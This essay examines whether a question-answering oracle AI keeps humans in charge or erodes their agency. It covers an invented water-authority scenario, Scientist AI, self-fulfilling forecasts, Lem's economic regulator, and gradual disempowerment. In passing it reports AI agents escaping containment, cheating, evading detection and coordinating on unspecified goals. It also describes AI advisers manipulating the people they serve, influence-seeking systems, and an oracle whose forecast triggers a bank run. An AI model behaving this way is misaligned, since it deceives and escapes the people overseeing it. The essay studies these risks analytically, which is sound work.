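# When an AI Oracle Answers Every Question and Humans Carry Out Its Advice: The Loss of Human Agency and Judgement

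## What the scenario supposes

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It has no robots or bank account, so its answers have effects only when a person reads them and acts. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a web forum that has long discussed the idea, attributes the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of that discussion is about safety in a narrow sense, namely whether a machine far cleverer than its makers would do less damage if it could only answer questions.

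The scenario supposes an oracle that never lies, never tries to escape, and answers any question better than the best human experts, including questions about budgets and marriages as well as water pipes and tumours. No law requires people to follow its advice, but they do because it works, and over the years they get into the habit of doing whatever it recommends. Ministers still sign bills and citizens still vote. There is disagreement about whether anything has gone wrong in such a world and, if so, how badly.

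### Oracles, agents and control

An oracle is usually contrasted with agent AI, which pursues goals by taking actions itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, explains the appeal of agent AI. Users often cannot spell out every step of a task in advance, so they give the machine an end goal and some constraints and let it find the means. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to dictate each turn, and the car must brake in a split second without consulting anybody. But humans lose control when they delegate in this way.

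With an oracle, people would ask for advice and carry it out themselves. They might still leave the choice of what to do to the oracle, much as a driver following a satellite navigator through a strange town steers the car but doesn't choose the route.

The scenario supposes that people keep the final say over everything but lose effective control over most of it. The final say is the formal right to accept or reject a recommendation. Effective control is the practical ability to understand a recommendation, reject it and get a different outcome. A driver following directions has the final say at every junction, but has effective control only with some knowledge of the town, or at least a map.

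Agency is the capacity to set one's own goals and change the world to reach them. Autonomy is directing one's life by one's own reasons and values, free of another's control. When engineers call a machine autonomous, they mean only that it runs without a human controller. A superb adviser may help someone reach their goals more reliably while also supplying more and more of those goals, which would strengthen one part of agency and weaken the other.

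Critical thinking means testing a claim against evidence and reasons before accepting it. Its opposite here is deference, which means adopting a source's answer because the source gave it, without weighing the reasons. Everyone defers to others about most things, and it is sensible to do so. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. Within a few years, people would notice pilots or doctors getting rusty. But because people don't miss skills they never had, the failure to acquire them probably matters more over generations.

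### A water authority asks for help

An invented city illustrates the scenario. Its water authority serves a million people from two reservoirs and a field of wells. An elected board runs the authority, with a staff of engineers and one good hydrologist.

In the first year the board asks the oracle only for facts, such as how much the mains leak and how full the reservoirs will be in September if the spring stays dry. The oracle's answers are more accurate than those of the authority's own models. If anything, the board's agency has grown, because it has better information and humans still decide nearly everything: which problem deserves attention, what they might do about it, and how to weigh cheap water against the health of the river. They can also check the oracle's answers, for example when the hydrologist measures the reservoirs in September.

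A few years later the city is expanding, and the board asks the oracle for options. It returns four plans for the next thirty years: a higher dam, a programme of leak repair, recycled wastewater, and steeper tariffs for heavy users. The board members hold public hearings, argue for months and pick leak repair. They still choose by their own values, but they no longer decide which plans are on the list. Perhaps the oracle left out a fifth plan, a deal with the farmers upstream, and nobody thought to ask why. Kurtz (2018) identified this kind of loss in *Advice from the Oracle*, an essay from the early 1990s on information retrieval for astronomers. On Kurtz's account, people lose some control over their lives when machines make key decisions, and also when machines only select which information reaches the human who decides.

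Then a drought arrives and the hearings take too long, so the board asks for one recommendation. The oracle recommends recycled wastewater and gives its reasons in twelve pages. The board now only votes yes or no. The oracle weighs the river against the bills, although the board can still take that task back. The board can realistically vote no as long as the hydrologist can read the twelve pages and point to the one she doubts. In the first year of this arrangement, the board rejects two of ten recommendations and later finds that the oracle was right about both, so voting no begins to look irresponsible.

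Eventually the board stops asking the oracle specific questions. Each Monday the oracle sends a document with the week's pump schedules, contracts and tariffs, and the chair signs it. The hydrologist has retired, and the authority did not replace her because she had so little left to do. A new member who dislikes the tariff can vote against it, but she cannot say what would happen to the pumps if she won. She could find out only by asking the oracle, which would also write the replacement. The board still has every formal power it had in the first year, but in practice it decides only whether to keep signing.

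The oracle's answers in this story may all be good. The mains may leak less than ever, and the river may be full of fish. Nobody voted to hand over the water supply, and each step was sensible given the one before it. The oracle only gave advice and never opened a valve, but an adviser whose advice people always follow may change the world about as much as a machine that acts. The LessWrong entry makes a related point about very capable oracles, that a system with even a narrow output channel is not causally isolated from the world.

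Kurtz held that the questioner is responsible for accepting advice, even when one machine both supplies the information and makes the "decision". That seems right as a description of the chair's legal position on Monday morning, but it is harder to see how the chair could live up to that responsibility. Kurtz also thought it almost inconceivable that, within a lifetime, people would trust a machine's scientific judgements as much as a senior astronomer's, and expected this to limit what they would let machines do. The scenario assumes there is no such limit.

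### Good answers, several oracles, a way back

People who argue about this future often picture different versions of it, and some of their disagreement goes away once they agree on which version they mean. The three features that matter most are whether the answers are good or subtly faulty, whether there is one oracle or many, and whether people could stop obeying.

Supposing that the oracle's answers are good is a large assumption once it gives advice as well as facts. "Will the dam hold?" has a right answer that the city will eventually learn, but the answer to "Should we build the dam?" depends on what the city cares about. The LessWrong entry reports a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey, that distinguishes three kinds of system. A predictor produces probabilities for future data, a question-answerer computes the answer to a given question, and an advisor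 tells people what they ought to do. According to the taxonomy, building a safe advisor is as hard as building an AI that fully shares human values. The water board went from asking for facts to asking for advice within a few years without remarking on the difference.

In the faulty version, the answers pass whatever checks people still make but lead somewhere nobody would have chosen. *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI might go wrong gradually, describes investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use their profits to affect the world. The advisers around them manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. The investors still have the final say, but it has no real effect. To the people involved, this may look just like the version with good answers. The water board in its last phase could not tell which kind of oracle it had, so good answers cannot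 reassure the people who receive them, though they might reassure an outside observer.

Several oracles might help, because a disagreement between them about the tariff would at least show the board that there is something to look into. One of the scenarios in *60+ Possible Futures*, a list compiled on the same forum, gives every human a personal superintelligent assistant, and the assistants keep one another in check. But the oracles may not be independent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that applications in healthcare, finance and education already rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. The report adds that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. The board would get no warning from oracles that all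 made the same mistake. If they did disagree, somebody would have to judge between them, which takes the skill that the board gave up.

In the scenario, the law allows people to stop obeying the oracle, but stopping is harder in practice. A city that dropped its oracle after two years would pay a bit more for water and manage, but after forty years it might have no one who understood the pumps. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) advise organisations to assess in advance whether they could restore human decision-making. They argue that this would require human expertise, institutional knowledge and the "deliberative infrastructure" needed to reverse course. The water authority would therefore need a hydrologist, some record of why the pumps run as they do, and a board that can still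 debate decisions. Moon and Boudreaux argue that the danger arises because no single change along the way appears catastrophic, a description that fits the water authority fairly well.

These features can vary independently. If there are many oracles, their answers are good and people can easily stop relying on them, the scenario is not very different from a world with excellent consultants. If one faulty oracle advises everybody and nobody can do without it, almost everyone would call the result a disaster. The scenario is hard to judge when the answers are good but people can no longer do without them.

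### Where the scenario sits in the literature

The scenario has no settled place in writing about AI risk. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) made an early attempt to give it one. Its table sorts possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is, from today's narrow systems to one that spans the galaxy, and by whose agency is involved. The table has a column for "Tool AI, Oracle AI" under the heading "No agency", where tool AI means, roughly, software that people use as an instrument and that has no goals of its own. For narrow AI, the examples in that column are a super-addictive drug and AI that speeds up work on other weapons of mass destruction, neither of which has much to do with taking advice.

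Turchin and Denkenberger's text comes closer, since it mentions an oracle that predicts something which looks good but is bad, and cites Stanisław Lem on machine advice with fatal remote consequences. Both belong to the version of the scenario in which the oracle's answers are faulty. The version with good answers falls outside their classification, because they count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe and expressly set aside lesser damage to humanity's future potential. They do discuss a benevolent AI that does people some incomprehensible good against their will, and they think this would be bad, since "we would lose the ability to define our future" and would live like pets or children. But that AI overrides people, whereas an oracle's users ask for its advice and consent to it, and it is not obvious that the same complaint applies to them.

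Newer catalogues treat the loss of agency as a separate category. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has separate headings for "overreliance and unsafe use" and "loss of human agency", both under human-computer interaction. The repository held over 1,700 coded risks by its *Repository Update* (2025), so a heading there does not show that many people think a risk is grave. Bengio and colleagues give risks to human autonomy a chapter among the systemic risks, next to the one on labour markets. As Computer Weekly summarised it, reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence that one has or could easily get. That claim is about the tools people use now, and it fits the water authority somewhere in its middle years.

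Lists of possible futures tend to be more optimistic. *60+ Possible Futures* places "Oracle AI" among the futures in which humanity survives and things stay "somewhat normal". The oracle answers truthfully and as the questioner intended. Its developers ask it how people can use it without abusing it, and it devises a governance scheme that then takes effect, so the oracle makes that world's first major political decision. The same group includes a "Democratic AI" that drafts policies and predicts their outcomes. Humans then vote, and the AI carries out only what a majority approves. This is the water board's middle period on the scale of a whole society, though the entry does not specify whether voters keep reading the proposals.

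Writers hold four competing views of this future. One is that an AI that only answers questions keeps humans in charge, because nothing happens until a person chooses to act. Another is that obeying such a machine leads to disasters nobody can foresee, because people who cannot judge advice will follow bad advice as well as good. Some writers think that losing the power to decide is itself the catastrophe, even if every answer is excellent. Others reply that following better advice is harmless, or at worst tolerable, much like trusting a good doctor.

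## The case that a question-answering AI keeps humans in charge

### Why an oracle looks safer than an agent

The case for oracles starts with the failures of agents. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described in September 2026 recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Those agents could act on their own, whereas an oracle with the same faults could only write a harmful answer.

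A more general argument is that a machine pursuing almost any goal in the world has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. An oracle with no goals in the world lacks that reason, and people decide both what to ask it and what to do with its answers.

Bostrom set out much of this case in *Superintelligence* (2014), comparing oracles with "genies", which carry out one command at a time, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad goals on their own. An oracle is easier to confine because it needs only a narrow channel to the outside. It also needs to understand less about what people want, because they can apply their own values to its answers. Bostrom noted that even an untrustworthy oracle could help with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If it names the street where the water main leaks, a crew can dig there and look.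 But he warned that an oracle would give its operators great power and little protection against their own foolishness.

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, rather than a single mind with long-term plans. One service might design a dam and a competing one might look for flaws in the design, while the city decides whether to build it. Some of these services would act directly, so they are not all oracles, but for oracles too, superhuman ability at a task doesn't require a machine with ambitions of its own.

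Both books mostly describe what a safe system would be like and do not explain how to train one. Connecting a machine to a screen instead of a robot is not enough to keep it from having goals.

### How Scientist AI would work

The most developed plan for building a question-answering AI is Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an alternative to agents. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the range of things a system can do. It plans to raise intelligence while limiting the other two.

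Today's chatbots are trained to imitate human text and then rewarded for answers that people approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that imitation can pass on human drives, and that rewards for approval favour answers that steer people. Their design changes both the data and how the model is trained.

The data step separates facts from claims. Suppose a water company's brochure says that a reservoir is clean. The dataset would record that the company said so, with the source and date, while a direct measurement of the water could be recorded as a fact. The system must then treat "the reservoir is clean" as a hidden variable and estimate its probability, since one possible reason the company made the claim is that it is true. This would let the system learn from human writing without learning to imitate it.

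The developers train a predictor on these data to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner with certain prior beliefs would assign to a statement after considering all the evidence. The predictor can answer immediately, or it can first work through intermediate statements that a second component proposes and that users can read. This is similar to how a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging whether a conjecture is true.

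The most important requirement is consequence invariance, a term from Bengio and colleagues. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward or select it for what happens after people read its answers. If a city follows a forecast and its reservoir overflows, the overflow may enter a later dataset as one more observation, but nobody may use it to choose the version of the predictor that leads to the best results. Ordinary, auditable software surrounds the predictor and includes a guardrail. The guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a given harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

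The mathematical part of the safety case is a bound:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors that fit the training objective about equally well, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both numbers are invented), the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require a predictor to give false reassurance many times, in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards that pattern. But these arguments only make small values plausible, and the theorem assumes a limit on C without proving it. A critic could accept the theorem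 and still doubt that a real training run would stay within that limit.

The bound also applies only to hidden goals in the predictor itself. It does not cover mistakes from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. Even an honest predictor will miss a hazard if the data hold no sign of it. For the data step, Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no finished algorithm.

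In late 2026 the project is well funded but has no product. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale, and in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November, the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will monitor other AI systems. They would block an agent's action whenever the estimated risk crossed a threshold, with no person deciding each case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also lists agentic extensions as a direction of current research. So the leading oracle project may well produce technology for safer agents before it produces an adviser for water boards.

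### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Proponents of oracles concede that answers change the world, because people act on them. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the example of election forecasts that influence the result. Researchers call this performative prediction, and it causes trouble even when the oracle is perfectly honest.

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of a run this month if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors follow the oracle closely, and each percentage point in its forecast adds 0.8 points to the real chance. If the oracle publishes 2%, the chance rises to 3.6%, so the forecast is too low. If it publishes 3.6% instead, the chance rises to about 4.9%. The only accurate forecast is 10%, because 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. By publishing it, the oracle makes a run five times as likely as it would be with no forecast.

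The problem gets worse if depositors behave like a crowd. Suppose they ignore any forecast below 50%, which leaves the chance of a run at 2%, but panic at anything higher, which pushes it to 99%. The oracle can then publish either 2% or 99% and be exactly right, and a reward for accuracy may favour the wrong one. A common way to score a forecast is to count a run as 1 and no run as 0, subtract the forecast, and square the difference. On average, the 2% forecast then has an error of about 0.02 and the 99% forecast an error of about 0.01. An oracle that minimised its error and took its own influence into account would therefore publish 99% and start the run.

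Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call such an oracle "consequence-aware". They would much prefer a "consequence-blind" one, which ignores the effects of its own predictions when choosing among them, but they think it unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to train for it. Historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast changed the outcome, so two oracles could do equally well on the data and still behave quite differently once depositors start reading their forecasts.

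Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two ways to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate. Its makers could let it choose only from a short list of answers they consider safe, or reward it only when nobody sees its answer, so that it answers as if nobody ever would. The second method produces forecasts that can become wrong once people read them. Depositors who react to every percentage point, for example, would make such a forecast wrong.

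In Scientist AI, by contrast, the predictor would estimate what follows from publishing each possible forecast, and the surrounding software would choose among the self-consistent ones by explicit rules that people can audit. For the bank, a rule that favours safety would presumably choose 2%. This seems better than leaving the choice to whatever the training happened to produce. But somebody has to write the rule, and banks are an easy case. If an election would go to whichever of two candidates the oracle predicted, a rule for choosing between the forecasts would choose the government. The 2025 paper suggests withholding such answers. That may work for elections, but a water board asks for advice because it means to act on the answer.

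Self-fulfilling forecasts can return when several oracles are in use at once. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies, each with an oracle that answers as if its own forecast were hidden but accounts for people reading the other's. Each oracle then adjusts to the other. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of interacting predictors to future work.

### Whether an obeyed oracle is an agent

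A forecast influences people, but they still decide for themselves what to do. In this scenario, the oracle supplies whole plans and people carry them out as written, so critics doubt that there is any difference between the oracle and an agent.

The argument goes back to an exchange in 2012. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which computes a good route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, disagreed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) and restated part of his objection more bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). To find a plan that works in the real world, a machine has to search through a vast number of possible actions, predict where they lead and rank the results. On this view, the danger comes from that search, which is finished before anyone sees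 the plan. If people could foresee all the plan's effects, they would have had little need for the machine to find it. If they follow a plan they cannot assess, it makes little difference that humans carry it out.

Suppose the water board asks for the plan that gives the city the cheapest water over thirty years. The oracle returns a plan that meets that goal but leaves the wells full of salt in year thirty-one. The question didn't cover what would happen after thirty years, and a powerful search found a plan that exploited the gap. The oracle didn't deceive the board or aim to harm the city. An AI that acted without human involvement might have done the same if given the same instruction.

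Bengio and colleagues grant part of this in the 2025 paper, where they write that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continuously feeding back the results of each action. They have in mind bad actors who want money or weapons, but the water board does the same thing with no bad intent. Every Monday it follows the oracle's instructions, and the oracle bases the next Monday's instructions on the new meter readings.

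Defenders of oracles reply that an answer, unlike an agent's action, need not be chosen for its consequences. If the board resists, an agent with a goal has reason to reword its advice, flatter the chair or leave out an awkward fact. A disinterested predictor gives the same probability whether or not anyone likes it. Drexler extends this point to advice by distinguishing two things an adviser could maximise. Suppose one plan would save the city $10 million a year but has a 30% chance of winning the vote, while another would save $6 million and has a 90% chance. An adviser that maximises the savings actually achieved will recommend the smaller plan, which saves $5.4 million on average rather than $3 million. It would also gain from any trick that won more votes. An adviser that maximises the savings *if the board agrees* will recommend the larger plan and gains nothing by persuasion.

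This answers the worry about manipulation well, but it helps less when the board always agrees. Every plan then has a 100% chance of acceptance, so both advisers recommend the same one, and both found it by ranking plans by their effects. The reply therefore seems right about forecasts and much weaker about plans. Engineers who draw up four plans and ask what would happen under each have done the searching themselves. If they ask for the best plan instead, a machine has to do the searching, either inside the oracle or in software that puts a million questions to a prediction-only system and keeps the highest-scoring answer.

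Together, the oracle and the obedient board pursue a goal by taking actions, which makes the pair fairly close to an agent. The remaining safety advantage is that the board sets the goal with its question and can reject the plan or ask something else. That could be a large advantage, but only if the board can tell when it needs to do either.

### What the human decision has to add

Some answers are easy to check, as with the leaking main. It is harder to tell how much having the final say helps when the adviser is far better than the person it advises. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment to test this. A chess player receives advice from an oracle much stronger than either player. At the start of the game, the player is randomly assigned either a friendly oracle or a deceptive one that tries to make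 the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which oracle it is, and the odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it. The player chooses a move before seeing the advice, then can keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggests, so the experimenters can see when the advice changes the player's move.

At first all the players would be machines, because training would take millions of games. Humans could take the weaker player's role later. Researchers could measure how likely the oracle must be to be friendly before the player does better by listening to it than by ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because it would mean that the player was worse at telling good advice from bad.

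A friendly oracle's strongest moves can look strange to a weaker player, and a deceptive oracle can give any explanation that a friendly one can. The friendly oracle might therefore have to suggest only moves whose point the player can see, even when stronger ones are available. Similarly, a water board that accepted only plans it understood would be safer, but it would lose some of the benefit of having an oracle.

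Miller and colleagues also point out that blind obedience is sometimes the best policy. If a prize lies behind one of ten doors and the player has no idea which, an oracle with only a 15% chance of being friendly is still worth following, because a guess succeeds 10% of the time. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position might as well take the advice, and much the same is true of a city two weeks from running out of water. They want to keep such cases out of the experiment, because a player who follows advice blindly reveals nothing about how to judge it. Humans may be right to accept the advice in these cases, but their decision does not act as a check on the oracle.

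The whole case for oracles depends on that check. Requiring a human decision before anything happens offers real protection if the board has effective control and would notice the salt in the wells, but it only briefly delays the oracle's instructions if the chair signs whatever arrives on Monday. An honest oracle wouldn't deliberately deceive the board, but somebody would still have to catch its mistakes and notice when the board had asked for the wrong thing. The proponents are therefore assuming that people will keep exercising real judgement even when the advice is nearly always good, and experiments can test that assumption.

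## The case that obeying machine advice leads to disasters nobody can see

Some writers value human judgement mainly because it catches mistakes. They think a society that accepts an oracle's advice without weighing it has given up a safety check, and will sooner or later act on advice that is wrong in a way nobody notices. They need not think that deciding for oneself is valuable in itself, and they would have little objection to an infallible, benevolent guardian like the one Krook imagines.

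### Lem's economic regulator

Stanisław Lem made an early version of this argument in *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 book about the future of technology, under the heading "The Dangers of Electrocracy". He started from a proposal by Stafford Beer, a pioneer in applying the theory of control and feedback to business. Beer wanted an automatic "brain" to run a steel mill while a board of owners made the general decisions. Lem thought the board would have less control over moral questions than it seemed, because the brain would still lay off workers or cut their pay whenever running the mill efficiently required it.

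A country might therefore put a higher machine in charge of the factory machines. Lem called it a black box, because nobody, including its designers, can know how it works inside. It learns from its mistakes and regulates the economy to keep it in equilibrium with a high standard of living.

In Lem's first example, population growth threatens that equilibrium. The machine is told about a harmless chemical that leaves women fertile on only a few days a year, and it decides to add the chemical to the country's drinking water. The plan works only if it stays secret, since people would otherwise drink from rivers and wells. Lem therefore supposes that the machine's program makes it publish every change it intends. A human advisory board reads the plan and stops it by pulling a "safety brake".

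In the second, harder example, a medicine against tooth decay causes a genetic mutation as a side effect. The mutated gene is harmless by itself and reduces fertility only in combination with another mutated gene, which a baldness remedy has already been spreading for some time. The machine has no information about any of this, but it searches for correlations among millions of social phenomena and finds that population growth is lower where people use the tooth medicine.

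The machine reports the correlation to the board, as its program requires. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the animals don't take anything for hair loss. The machine goes on promoting the medicine by every means it has. Over time both genes become common and come together more often, and the birth rate falls.

The machine never lied or hid anything. Lem insisted that it was no "electronic Satan" and did not know what it was doing. The board took the report seriously and ran an experiment, as most people would want it to. Lem admitted that the example was crude but thought it realistic enough. He cited thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed to pregnant women before anyone knew it caused severe birth defects.

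This kind of harm is easy to miss at first because few people carry both genes. In an invented example where 1% of people carry each gene and the genes spread independently, only one person in 10,000 carries both. If each gene reaches half the population, one person in four carries both, so the combination has become 2,500 times as common while each gene has become 50 times as common. This example ignores the details of inheritance, which would delay the harm further. A machine with the records of a whole country might detect the faint early signal, but an ordinary clinical trial would not, even with human volunteers.

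The board did have one warning, the correlation itself, but set it aside because its scientists could find no cause. A stricter board could have refused anything correlated with falling births. But births also tend to fall as people move to cities and as girls stay longer at school, so that rule would have blocked many things people want.

### Why the safety brake fails

Lem expected the brake to fail in most cases, partly because few plans are as blatant as drugging the water supply. The board usually won't know whether it should stop a given plan. If it pulls the brake too often, the machine can no longer regulate anything, and Lem thought society would then fall into chaos. He also doubted that the board would represent everyone. He remarked that such a board in the United States of the early 1960s would have blocked free health care.

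The machine also adapts. After two or three vetoes it might encourage people to marry later or arrange economic rewards for small families, and if that failed it would try something still more roundabout. The vetoes therefore remove only the plans whose effects people can recognise.

More testing would help, but only up to a point. If people use 1,000 different treatments, there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, too many to run trials on them all. The machine's designers also couldn't list every outcome to forbid. Lem suggested that after a hundred years, prosperity might turn out to have come with a short tail on every sixth child, or a general fall in intelligence, because clever people make the regulator's task harder. He also pointed out that a society's goals change, so a machine that served them well at the start might later work against them.

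Turchin and Denkenberger's summary of Lem's story makes it easier to dismiss. In the story, the machine's goal is stable prosperity, which almost any government would approve, and it targets the birth rate only as a means to that goal. In the summary, humans have given an oracle AI the dangerous goal of stopping population growth, so a reader could reasonably conclude that people should not give an oracle goals like that. The summary also has the oracle advise people to use a certain toothpaste and, separately, a certain baldness treatment. Lem's machine promotes only the tooth medicine, because the baldness remedy is already in circulation, so nobody could have caught the problem by comparing two pieces of its advice.

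They have reason to change the machine's role, since Lem's original machine is a ruler with some power to act, not an oracle. But an oracle whose advice everyone followed would have spread the tooth medicine just as widely.

### Plans that only look good

Lem's disaster comes from a cause nobody thought to look for. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which includes the example of the investors whose advisers only make them feel influential, describes a more general problem that doesn't depend on bad luck with genes.

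Christiano argues that machine learning will make people far better at pursuing goals that give fast, measurable feedback than at pursuing goals that don't, because it can try an enormous number of strategies when results are quick to measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work if the campaigner wants to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether that has succeeded, so somebody has to understand the question. Similarly, police forces can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and governments can measure how satisfied people say they are more easily than whether they live well.

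The water board might judge its oracle by the number of complaints. Sound pipes reduce complaints, but so does a complaint form that takes forty minutes to fill in. If the oracle searches through enough plans for the one with the fewest predicted complaints, it will find some that work by making it harder to complain, and the board will see only that the number went down.

How bad this gets depends on how the measure relates to what people want. Suppose each plan's score is its real benefit plus an unrelated quirk that makes it look good, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then about half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is real, however many plans the oracle searches. The board would get less than the scores suggest, but it would still gain from a wider search. Things go wrong if it is much easier to make a plan look good than to make it better, or if the tricks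 that make it look good do real damage. Christiano expects this to happen eventually, with companies making their profits mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. His essay makes that plausible, but it doesn't estimate how quickly the measures would diverge from what people want.

For a while people would notice and repair the damage by choosing better measures or banning the worst tricks. Christiano thinks the system would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning to fix, so people would need machines for the repairs too, and those machines would also pursue something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals, so the usual indicators would show no trouble. Many people would vaguely sense that something had gone wrong, but there might never be a definite moment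 when they agreed that it had.

The essay's second half describes a faster disaster. Training might produce systems that seek influence. They would start by being useful, for instance by giving reasonable policy advice so that more people consult them. Then a war or a cyberattack could set off failures in many automated systems at once, when people can no longer manage without them. Bengio and colleagues propose a disinterested predictor that is meant to have no such hidden goals. But the essay also points out that a society good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized one that would serve as a warning, and this applies to honest machines too.

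### Institutions that stop needing people

Lem and Christiano both describe machines whose advice is bad in some hidden way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a disaster could happen even if every AI did what its user asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and markets treat people tolerably well partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to hire people and please them. Governments that depend on taxes and soldiers have had good reason to educate their citizens and give them rights, while governments funded by oil can ignore theirs. Even a dictator needs police who are willing to obey. If AI takes over the work, elections and shops may carry on as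 before, but institutions will lose the pressure to treat people well that came from needing them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this pressure because they have never lived without it.

Several feedback loops then make matters worse. Companies that profit from replacing staff can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which brings looser rules and more profit. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines more necessary. The water authority created a small shortage of this kind when it decided not to replace its hydrologist.

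A remedy in one part of society can also weaken people in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but citizens have less power over the state because they need its payments and it no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and "what the law even is". In the milder outcome, crime falls and public services improve while people lose the ability to steer society. In the harsher one, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these resources to more profitable use. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence humans still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues, but they say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

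The thesis fits AI agents better than oracles. In a world of oracles, people still lay the pipes and staff the police stations, so the state still needs their labour, though no longer their judgement. That loss could matter a good deal. A police officer can protect other citizens by recognising that an order is unlawful and refusing it, but one who asks the oracle whether the order is lawful and does whatever it recommends adds no protection beyond what the oracle already gives.

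*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and find ways around it. Each time they do, it says, they become less able to exercise judgement, until nobody has the expertise or the standing to contest a decision, even though people keep their votes and formal authority throughout.

In a more sceptical reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the thesis contains only feedback that makes things worse and treats society as a passive onlooker. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike in 2023 over the use of AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance as AI spreads, and thinks it could change or reverse the course of events. He also expects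 Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

This seems a fair criticism of any forecast in which people lose their jobs and do nothing, although Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The criticism has less force against hidden errors, because people resist harms they can see and blame on somebody. Nobody would have marched against a tooth medicine that had passed its tests.

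*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, so humans would be permanently disempowered only if they lost their influence and had no realistic way to restore it. The water authority's arrangement does not yet meet that test, as long as the city could still hire and train another hydrologist.

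### A mediocre machine that people trust

An AI doesn't have to be brilliant to do this sort of damage. One dystopian short story, posted online with a long commentary, begins with a property developer who designs a block of flats by chatting with an architecture bot. The bot agrees to every request, including ornate steps that block wheelchair access, and it leaves out the boiler room. The developer still makes more money than he would have with human architects, so the bots become widespread and tenants end up living in mouldy flats.

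The same thing then happens in one profession after another. Experts protest, but the public has heard that they only want to protect their jobs. A shrinking number of experts fix the machines' mistakes out of public view. Eventually the government connects an AI early-warning system to its nuclear weapons. The system has passed its safety benchmarks and more than a million hours of simulations, and an executive has asked a chatbot ten times whether it is sure about the idea. A few months later, the system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles.

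The story's author thinks all this is very unlikely, partly because the public would turn against AI long before then. The story also has AI progress slowing drastically, which has not happened. But the mechanism only requires people's trust in a machine to grow faster than its competence, and that can happen at any level of competence.

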